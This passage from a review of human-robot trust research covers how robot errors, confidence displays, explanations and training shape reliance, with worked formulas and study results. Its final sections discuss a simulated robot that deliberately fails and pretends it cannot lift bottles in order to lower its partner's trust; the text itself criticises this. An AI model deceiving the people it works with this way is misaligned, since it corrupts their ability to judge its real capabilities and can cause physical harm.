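The responsive robot's higher rating may have been partly deserved, since it gave helpful guidance in 84 percent of exchanges, compared with 68 percent for the plain version, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. Its encouragement may also have made it seem more reliable than it was. Because the responsive robot did several things at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of useful help from that of a friendly manner.

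The main analysis left out five people because speech recognition had failed in more than 60 percent of their exchanges. When the researchers included them, the responsive robot's advantage in overall trust fell by about half and was no longer clear. Those five sessions had the most repeated failures, so a friendly manner may raise trust least when the robot fails most often. That would help calibration, but five sessions are too few to establish it.

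## How robot mistakes change the results of the team

A robot's mistake can affect a team's results directly, by spoiling a piece of work, and indirectly, by changing how people rely on the robot afterwards. The change in reliance can do more damage than the mistake itself or make up for part of it. Most experiments that score a joint task can't separate the two effects.

### When rejecting advice helps

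Suppose a robot says whether each part on a production line is defective, and its partner accepts or rejects each answer. Let *r* be the robot's reliability, *a* the chance that the partner accepts correct advice, and *b* the chance that the partner accepts wrong advice. The team is right if the robot is right and the partner accepts. It is also right if the robot is wrong and the partner rejects the advice, because a yes-or-no question has only one other answer. Therefore

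team accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*)

If a robot is 90 percent reliable and its partner accepts every answer, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.90. If the partner rejects one answer in five, right or wrong, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. A selective partner who accepts 97 percent of correct answers and only 40 percent of wrong ones raises it to 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.93.

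A team would score 1.00 if the robot made no mistakes and its partner accepted all its advice. The robot's mistakes alone lower that score by 10 percentage points. If the partner is equally suspicious of all the advice, the score falls by another 16 points. A partner who accepts advice selectively recovers about 3 of the 10 points lost to the robot's mistakes.

If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, *a* and *b* have the same value *s*, and the formula becomes

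(1 − *r*) + *s*(2*r* − 1)

If a robot is right more than half the time, team accuracy falls as the acceptance rate, *s*, falls. At 90 percent reliability, each 10-point drop in *s* lowers team accuracy by 8 points. A visible mistake therefore helps on this kind of task only if it teaches people where the robot fails.

The selection also has to be quite sharp. The team does better than the robot alone only if

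(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) > *r* / (1 − *r*)

The left side is how many times more likely the partner is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. For the partner to improve on the robot's results, this ratio must exceed 9 if the robot is 90 percent reliable and 24 if it is 96 percent reliable. The selective partner above has a ratio of 20, so they would improve on the first robot's results but slightly worsen the second's, from 96 percent to 95.5 percent.

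Suspicion does less harm if people redo the work they reject instead of giving the opposite answer. The last two columns of the table below assume that people get 90 percent of the redone tasks right, whether or not the robot was right.

| Partner of a 90% reliable robot | Accuracy if rejecting means giving the opposite answer | Accuracy if the partner redoes the task | Tasks redone per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
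| Accepts everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Equally suspicious of all advice | 0.74 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Selective | 0.93 | 0.95 | 9 |

In this case, the equally suspicious partner loses time rather than accuracy. An experiment that scored only accuracy would miss that cost.

### Separating the two effects

A team with a faulty robot can score lower than a team with a flawless one even if nobody's trust has changed, because the faulty robot does less of the work correctly. To isolate the effect on people, researchers have to hold the robot's contribution constant. For example, they could show mistakes to only one group, then give both groups robots that perform equally well and compare scores only from that point on. The Georgia Tech experiment in a smoke-filled hallway came close to this design, since the robot gave the same directions in the main emergency whether or not it had got lost earlier.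 But everyone followed the robot, so the two groups had the same result.

Another solution is to score work that the robot's mistakes can't directly affect. Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues did this in *Errare humanum est* (2016), an experiment in which people competed against a robot. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of research on robot failures, reports that people performed significantly worse when the robot made mistakes. The robot's wrong answers didn't count against its human opponent, so the drop must have come from how people responded to the robot.

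Trust is unlikely to explain the drop in people's performance, however, because they had no need to rely on a rival. The robot's mistakes may have distracted them, or they may have tried less hard against a weaker opponent. Distraction could also lower a person's performance in a team without changing how much they rely on the robot, so a difference in scores may not be due to trust even when the robot's contribution is constant.

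A study by Rodriguez shows that a team score can be misleading when the robot's contribution varies. In an on-screen game, 104 people each played 20 rounds of 30 seconds, working with two software agents, a Chaser and an Interceptor, to catch a moving target. Random noise disturbed the agents' aim about 10 percent of the time for half the participants and 75 percent for the other half. The teams with the noisier agents caught the target more often.

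| Average catches per round | Less noise | More noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.45 | 1.38 | −0.07 |
| Chaser | 0.85 | 1.23 | +0.38 |
| Interceptor | 1.20 | 1.26 | +0.06 |
| Whole team | 3.50 | 3.87 | +0.37 |

The whole gain came from the Chaser. With little noise, it followed the target in circles, but with more noise it covered more of the arena, much like the Interceptor. Neither people's own catches nor their trust in the agents changed significantly. Rodriguez writes that the person with the steadier agents did better in 91 percent of pairs, but the published test statistic implies about 51 percent, or almost no difference.

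The noise made the Chaser better at its job, so the "low-reliability" Chaser was probably the more reliable one. The results therefore don't support Rodriguez's suggestion that a "good enough" agent may be a better teammate than a perfect one.

### Whether people still help a robot that fails

The box-moving experiment, *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, looked at another possible effect of mistakes, that people stop helping the robot. In the second game, the faulty robot was scripted to break eight of the 25 boxes, put four in the wrong place and go for three out of order. The table compares the first game with the second.

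| Average | Robot worked in both games | Robot failed in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Seconds to respond to the robot's call for help | 12.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 30.4 |
| Times the person called the robot for help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together for each one carried alone | 1.11 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 0.83 |

Trust fell sharply, and people took twice as long to respond to the failing robot, while those with the working robot became faster. The changes in calling for help and in carrying boxes together were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Response times varied a lot after the failures, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, so a few very slow people may account for much of the increase.

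More people with the faulty robot started with the light boxes, which was sensible because they could carry those without it. More of them also carried medium boxes alone, which was probably a poor decision because it was slow. The script had the robot break four of the eight medium boxes, so even if half of all shared trips failed, sharing would have delivered far more boxes in the same time.

The researchers recorded the team score but didn't use it to judge participants, because the robot's scripted errors lowered it directly. How much the errors lowered it also depended on the participants, because someone who carried every medium box alone gave the robot no chance to break one. A third game in which the robot worked properly for everyone would have shown whether the lost trust still lowered the score after the errors stopped.

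### Low trust and poor results in aircraft teams

Teams that do badly often report less trust, but low trust may not have caused the bad results. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) studied 22 teams that flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. Two participants in each team, a navigator and a photographer, exchanged text messages with a "synthetic" pilot, who was actually a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary.

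The teams flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers introduced failures that the teams had limited time to overcome. In some, a shared display stopped giving correct information. In others, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. Teams overcame about 65 percent of both kinds. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny doing so, and only 41 percent of teams reported this in time.

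That last figure suggests over-reliance, since the researchers had warned the navigators about the forbidden area during training. The teams had also already seen the same pilot misunderstand them. But misread messages give little warning that a pilot will misreport where it is going, so people may have learned from the earlier failures to check the wrong things. Some teams may also have been too busy to notice.

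McNeese and colleagues then sorted the teams by performance. Members of low-performing teams were less willing than members of medium-performing teams to tell the pilot about their own mistakes (3.31 versus 4.35 on a five-point scale). High-performing teams fell in between, at 3.79, so trust did not rise steadily with performance. Of the 25 items on the questionnaire, this was the only one about the pilot on which the groups differed significantly.

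The paper says in one place that low trust causes performance problems, but elsewhere it leaves open which causes the other. Some of the results better fit the idea that poor performance lowers trust. People in low-performing teams also trusted their human teammate less than people in high-performing teams did, which would make sense if a bad result lowers trust in everyone involved. All the teams faced the same kinds of failure, so there was no group with a flawless pilot to help settle the question.

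Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. The second questionnaire came right after the cyber-attack, so the drop may reflect that one serious failure rather than a gradual loss of trust. The paper describes its answer scale in opposite ways in two places, so these results depend on the assumption, also used in its analysis, that higher numbers mean stronger agreement.

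### When failures happen and who takes control

When a mistake changes how much a person relies on a robot, the change affects more tasks if the mistake happens early. Suppose a robot is 90 percent reliable over 100 yes-or-no tasks, and its partner accepts all its advice until one particular mistake, then becomes equally suspicious of all of it. The team can expect about 76 correct answers if that happens after ten tasks, and about 88 if it happens after 90. The robot makes ten mistakes on average in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to how long the partner remains suspicious.

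Comparing early and late failures can also hold the robot's contribution constant, as long as the periods of failure are equally long and the work is equally hard. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot through difficult scenarios in which its autonomous control became less reliable at different points. These drops affected people's trust, how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy, and how they judged their own performance.

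People's trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If they partly judged the robot by their own driving, they could lose trust in a reliable robot after driving badly themselves, then switch to manual control when the robot would have done better. The self-ratings don't show whether this happened, because people can misjudge their own performance too.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) followed up by measuring trust during the run. Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that drops in reliability early in the run affected trust differently from drops in the middle or at the end.

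The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. The feedback made no difference to trust, but it helped people choose better when to drive and when to let the robot drive. It also increased their workload and made them switch between the two more often. A team can divide its work better while its trust ratings stay the same, and measuring only trust would not reveal this improvement.

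Designers could choose when a robot makes mistakes. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a planner that sometimes makes a robot fail on purpose, which causes a small loss but is meant to improve the team's later results.

### Errors that people can predict

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that learning where a machine fails improves results, although the study tested software rather than a robot. Online workers watched objects on a virtual assembly line while an AI system classified each one as defective or not. Workers could accept the system's answer or press a button to get the correct one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button.

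If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Suppose Marvin gets 80 of 100 objects right. Someone who accepts all its answers earns $3.20 and loses $3.20, ending with nothing. Someone who knows which 20 objects it gets wrong can reject those answers and earn $3.20.

Workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, because the researchers generated the rule for defects at random. They could earn more only by learning what Bansal and colleagues call the error boundary, which separates the cases Marvin gets right from those it gets wrong. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

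Teams scored higher when the boundary between Marvin's successes and failures was simple, for example when it failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, which gave people more possible patterns to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results when they differ only in how easy their errors are to learn.

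The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected workers' choices. When all the errors fell on one side of the boundary, more workers made the right choice as the game went on, even if Marvin sometimes got objects on that side right. In a version where Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time on one side and 15 percent of the time on the other, the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to 50 percent.

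Some of that gap may come from the payoffs rather than from poor learning. Accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 1 cent where it was right 85 percent of the time, and 4 cents where it was always right. For a system with 80 percent accuracy overall, a worker who knew this fuzzier boundary perfectly would earn about 93 cents per 100 objects instead of $3.20. People had less to gain from learning it, and one loss cancelled the average profit from 16 accepted answers.

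Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but never found the pattern, so the results could overstate how well an ordinary group would learn.

Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update can make a system more accurate but its team less so, if the new version makes errors where people haven't learned to expect them. Suppose a robot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets ten wrong, all about wet parts. A partner who knows this rejects only those answers, so the team scores 100. An update fixes the errors on wet parts but introduces five elsewhere. The robot's score rises from 90 to 95, but a partner who doesn't change their habits now rejects ten correct answers and accepts five wrong ones, so the team's score falls to 85.

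In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) found that three-member teams of humans and AI performed worse when members had incompatible ideas of how the others worked. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of error.

### The best-scoring partner and the preferred one

How much people like a machine is a poor predictor of how well the team performs, as the popularity of some faulty robots suggests. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared preference with performance directly in a game where a person and an AI agent intercepted moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents and then chose the one they preferred, once with up to five targets on screen and once with up to 15.

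An agent called Ignorant went for the best targets it could find, regardless of what the person was doing. With few targets, it produced the highest team score, yet people chose it in only 20 percent of pairings. Another agent, Omit, planned the same way but avoided any target the person was already pursuing. Its team score was close behind, and people chose it 65 percent of the time. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, though the difference could be due to chance. People still strongly preferred Omit.

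People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Neither the person's score nor the agent's did much by itself to predict which agent people chose. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets the person was pursuing.

None of these agents made scripted mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how errors affect preference. Taking a partner's target is more like a social failure than a performance failure, since the team still gets the points. But the result suggests that a weaker robot can feel like a better teammate because it leaves more for the person to do, even when the team scores less.

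The preference could still affect results outside the laboratory, where people can often refuse to use a machine. In the game, participants had to play a full round with whichever agent they got. A workplace that installed the equivalent of Ignorant might perform slightly better while people used it, but lose that gain if they switched it off. Omit avoided most of that risk and scored only slightly lower.

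## Tests of designs that help people judge reliability

Raising people's trust in a robot is fairly easy, since an apology or a friendly manner can do it without improving the robot's performance. It is harder to get people to rely on the robot when it is likely to be right and step in when it is likely to be wrong. A design that achieves this should lead to a better division of work or fewer mistakes, even if trust ratings stay the same.

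### A robot that rates its own chances

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had a robot give people an advance estimate of how well it would do. In the online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task. They could see only the squares near the robot and those it had already explored. Debris could throw the robot off course when it was driving itself, and driving into a crater ended the task.

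For each map, the robot simulated its route 100 times and converted the results into one of five statements, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence in reaching the goal. Some participants got these reports, while others got statements chosen at random. The researchers also had the robot drive well for some participants and choose about half its moves at random for others. Everyone did some tasks without a report.

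| Comparison | Failed tasks | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good driving instead of erratic driving | Significantly fewer | Higher by 1.0 standard deviation for reliability and 1.1 for capability |
| Informed reports instead of no reports | Significantly fewer | Slightly higher, not significant (*p* = 0.25 for reliability, 0.06 for capability) |

Trust depended mostly on how well the robot drove. The reports reduced failures with almost no effect on trust.

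The paper shows the failure rates only in a chart. Conlon and colleagues describe the reduction from informed reports as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association from 0 to 1), but their test statistic implies about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The analysis also seems to treat every task as independent, although each person did about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

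People aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the failures they avoided became aborted tasks rather than successes. Aborting was sometimes sensible, though, because each task started with 5 bonus points, and people lost all 5 if they failed but only 3 if they aborted. If the only other option was to let the robot drive, aborting was the better choice once the chance of failure exceeded 60 percent.

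People also steered more when the robot reported bad confidence and less when it reported good confidence, but they tended to do so even when the reports were random. A robot that misjudges its own ability could therefore lead people to rely on it too much, even if its driving alone would not.

The erratic robot, which made half its moves at random, may have been such a case. According to the paper, the simulations used the robot's normal driving policy. If that was also true for the erratic robot, its "informed" reports reflected the difficulty of the map better than the robot's ability.

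### Live confidence displays

A report made before a task can't cover problems that develop later. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that was updated throughout the task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half could also see its current confidence level.

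Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no aid, or with a status or command display that gave information about ice. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, particularly with command displays.

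In Desai and colleagues' 2013 experiment with a remotely operated robot, live feedback also helped people choose when to drive the robot themselves, without changing their trust in it. In a newer test with AI assistants, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the system's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it was confident, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing when it was unsure didn't help them.

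Suppose a robot reports high confidence on 80 tasks and gets 95 percent of them right, and reports low confidence on another 20 and gets 60 percent right. Alone, it gets 88 of the 100 tasks right. If a partner takes over the 20 low-confidence tasks, the team gets 94 right when the partner is 90 percent accurate on them, but only 87 when the partner is 55 percent accurate, even though the robot's confidence display is equally accurate in both cases.

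A confidence score can also be accurate on average but leave out something the partner knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites theoretical work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez on this problem. For example, a robot that can't detect moisture might successfully grip 90 percent of dry parts and 40 percent of wet ones. If one part in five is wet, the robot's average success rate is 80 percent, so it is calibrated if it reports 80 percent confidence every time. But a partner who can see that a part is wet needs the 40 percent figure, which the robot can't provide.

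Vague expressions of doubt can make people suspicious of all advice. *Referential Uncertainty* also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept AI advice but did not improve their accuracy. As the earlier production-line example showed, rejecting right and wrong advice equally often can harm a team's performance more than the machine's own mistakes do.

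### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct misleading confidence scores. In each of 50 trials, 200 people saw moving coloured dots for a second, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

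The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The table gives the median confidence implied by the published settings.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
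| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust almost completely for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. When the overconfident AI stated 60 percent confidence, its answer was nearly always wrong, but when it stated 80 percent, it was right about 95 percent of the time. People working with this AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end.

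Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the reversed-confidence group, 44 percent of people were still at most 60 percent accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with two numbers, *b* for general trust in the AI and *w* for how strongly a person responds to its confidence. If the AI states confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows from

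log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the person takes the stated confidence at face value. A lower *b* corrects for overconfidence, and a negative *w* means the person treats high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers based on how far the estimate was from the result. In the reversed group, the successful learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15. The others ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the confidence scores but not to invert them.

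Learning would probably take much longer with a real robot. These participants saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes and got feedback on every one. A robot that is 96 percent reliable makes only about two mistakes in 50 tasks, and its partner may miss one or both. The confidence scores were also unusually informative, because a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97 percent of the time.

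Still, people also judge a machine by the accuracy they observe. *Referential Uncertainty* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of an AI's answers more than the AI's stated confidence did.

### Explaining an unexpected detour

A robot can surprise its partner without making a mistake. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. They had practised a route over a bridge, and the researchers had told them that keeping to the plan was crucial. On the actual mission, the robot turned off towards a riverbed.

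For half the participants, the robot took a detour silently. For the others, it announced that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. The detour then either got the team there two minutes early or led to quicksand and a failed mission.

Trust fell after the unexplained detour but stayed stable after the explained one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gap between the groups was 1.2 points just after the detour, 1.0 shortly before the mission's outcome and 0.8 after it. The outcome had a larger effect. People whose mission succeeded ended up trusting the robot 1.6 points more than those whose mission failed, and the explanation did not change the size of that difference.

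Some of the stable trust was reasonable, because a robot that leaves the agreed route without explanation might be lost or broken, and an explanation makes that less likely. But in this experiment, the explanation didn't indicate whether the new route would work. The detour failed for 20 of the 41 people who heard the explanation and 21 of the 41 who didn't.

For those 20 people, the explanation was also wrong, since the riverbed had not fully dried up. Their trust had stayed just as stable until they learned this. Even after the mission failed, people trusted the robot more if it had given the mistaken explanation than if it had stayed silent. They could reasonably have credited it with keeping them informed, but not with judging the river well.

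Participants had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have changed how much they relied on the robot. If they had been free to use the bridge, the explanation might have led more of them into the quicksand. The explanation did not increase their workload or make them worse at their other task, counting barrels. Because the other robot was silent, speech itself may also have affected trust, although the talking robot's routine updates had made no difference to trust during practice.

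In two experiments with AI assistants, adding or lengthening explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 49.8 percent of answers right after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

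Explanations seem to help more when they show where a machine may fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which such explanations improved reliance more than general accounts of the AI's reasoning. The robot at the river could have added that it couldn't determine whether the ground was firm. That might have lowered trust, but it would have given people a reason to check the riverbed before crossing.

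### Showing errors during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that operators who saw a decision aid fail during training checked it more afterwards. The benefit seems to have been specific to the kind of failure they had seen. Operators who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of ten faults during training. The aid later missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

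| Mistake by the operator | Only warned | Saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Seeing missed faults in training greatly improved people's response to the first missed fault in the test. After that, the group that had only been warned caught up, so they seem to have learned much the same lesson from that single failure. But in training, people can learn it where a missed fault does no harm.

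The training did not reduce how often people followed the wrong diagnosis. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 people, but both experiments suggest that people who see an aid fail at one function become more careful about that function and not about the others. This may be good calibration if the functions differ in reliability, but it means training has to cover each important kind of failure.

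*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment in which 88 engineering students used a similar aid. Half saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, followed by five or 20 correct ones. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5 percent of this group followed it, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had seen no earlier failure. Only 11 people in total made this mistake, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

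The early failure also lowered trust, which recovered slowly but never reached the level of the group that saw no failure. In the groups that worked with the aid the longest, people who had seen a failure checked 97 percent of the information needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Lower trust was accompanied by better checking and fewer mistakes, so fully restoring it might have made the team perform worse.

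However, five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. Four of them could not properly report what they had seen, and the fifth had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. Training that gets people to open the right displays may not get them to take in what the displays show.

These results are more hopeful than the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid uncritically. The two conflict less if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people in the Berlin experiments still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail.

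Recent studies have tested warnings and general instruction more than practice with failures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which people adopted an AI's biases less when they were warned. General training may not be enough, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the diagnostic accuracy of doctors exposed to wrong AI advice was 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9 percent. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

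Megalokonomou studied teachers' use of AI grading and argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that people need to see specifically how an AI goes wrong. Her team is still developing a training programme, so the article does not show that this approach works for teachers.

### Planning with a model of trust

A robot can also adapt its actions to how much its partner trusts it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object themselves. The team earns points according to the result.

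| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability above which letting the robot try pays off | Any | 67% | 75% |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it infers trust from these choices. To build the model, the researchers showed videos of the task to 222 people online. Participants chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust generally rose after a success and fell after a failure, and it fell furthest when it had been high.

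The model first converts trust into a belief *q*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object. If success earns *s* points and failure earns *f*, the expected score from letting the robot try is

*V* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

The model then predicts that the person will let it try with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*V*))

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to its partner having high trust (*q* = 0.9) or low trust (*q* = 0.5). For the glass, *V* is 1.8 with high trust and −3 with low trust, so the chance that the partner lets the robot try is 86 percent if trust is high and 5 percent if it is low. The robot's estimated probability of high trust then rises from 50 to about 95 percent if the partner lets it try, and falls to 13 percent if the partner steps in. With a bottle, letting the robot try would raise that probability only to 53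 percent, because even a distrustful partner has little reason to step in.

For each object it could move next, the robot then predicts how the person might respond, how the result would change their trust, and how that change would affect the remaining objects. It picks the action with the highest expected total score. The method is called a trust-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when something important is hidden.

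The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles, where people were least likely to step in, and left the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored changes in trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most points.

In the online experiment, with 201 people, teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher (*p* = 0.006). People stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot also scored higher in the experiment with a real robot and 20 people (*p* = 0.004). Nobody in that group stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass. Judging from the test statistics, the difference in scores was about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot, though the second figure is very uncertain because each group had only ten people.

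Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The order of the objects improved the result because it gave people's trust time to grow before the robot reached for the glass.

But the robot never failed in these experiments, so stepping in was always a mistake. If the robot had been bad at handling glasses, the same order could have led people to trust it after seeing it handle the bottles, and it could then have broken the glass. The experiments show that the method can reduce under-reliance on a capable robot, but not that it helps people recognise what a robot can't do.

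The results also don't show that the robot needed a model of trust. A fixed rule to start with the objects that would matter least if dropped might have worked as well, but no group had a robot that followed such a rule. The model that included trust fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that left it out, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

Other researchers have proposed adapting what a system tells people instead. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose a method for detecting and correcting poorly calibrated trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting explanations will help most if people get them only when their trust is low.

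### Failing on purpose

The trust-POMDP researchers also considered a robot that fails to pick up the glass 90 percent of the time. Its partner should step in but may trust it too much to do so. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which the robot could fail on purpose with any object, and they reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

The simulated robot reached for the can first to find out how much its partner trusted it. If the partner stepped in, trust was already low and the robot didn't need to reduce it. Otherwise, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the partner more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

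This robot averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The researchers rightly conclude that maximising trust can harm performance when a robot is likely to fail. But the comparison doesn't show that deliberate failure is a good way to reduce trust, because the two robots followed different plans throughout and the researchers didn't test a robot that used the same planner without failing on purpose.

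Neither robot could leave the glass to its partner. A robot that left the glass could have earned up to 2.9 points from the can and bottles. Even a person who cleared the whole table alone would have scored 0, better than −1.36. The researchers justify deliberate failure partly by noting that their arm couldn't speak, but a robot could instead stop short of the glass or show a warning light.

Deliberate failures carry safety risks that the simulation leaves out. It assigns no penalty to a dropped bottle because the bottles are sealed and the person can pick them up. In a factory, the object might be heavy or fall on someone's foot. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, counted dropped objects or tools in 11 of 126 documented accident events involving humanoid robots. This count doesn't show how often drops cause injuries, but it is a reason not to treat them as harmless.

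The robot also misleads its partner by pretending that it can't pick up bottles, so that the partner will doubt that it can handle the glass. In the model, people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Once real people learn that it sometimes fails on purpose, they can no longer treat its failures as evidence of what it can do. They may also stop believing its accurate warnings, as with a robot that breaks a promise.

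Even if nobody discovers the deception, it may lead people to distrust the robot on the wrong task. In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen an aid miss faults were no more careful about its diagnoses. Someone who sees a robot drop bottles might likewise take over the bottles, which it can handle well, and still leave it the glass. The trust-POMDP can't represent this outcome properly because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

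Demonstrating the real weakness avoids much of this. The robot could try to lift an unbreakable copy of the glass over a cushion while its partner watches. If it fails 90 percent of the time, it has a 99 percent chance of failing at least once in two attempts. The partner would learn that the robot has trouble with glasses and would have no reason to doubt it with bottles. But the copy would have to be as hard to grip as the real glass, or the demonstration could mislead people too.

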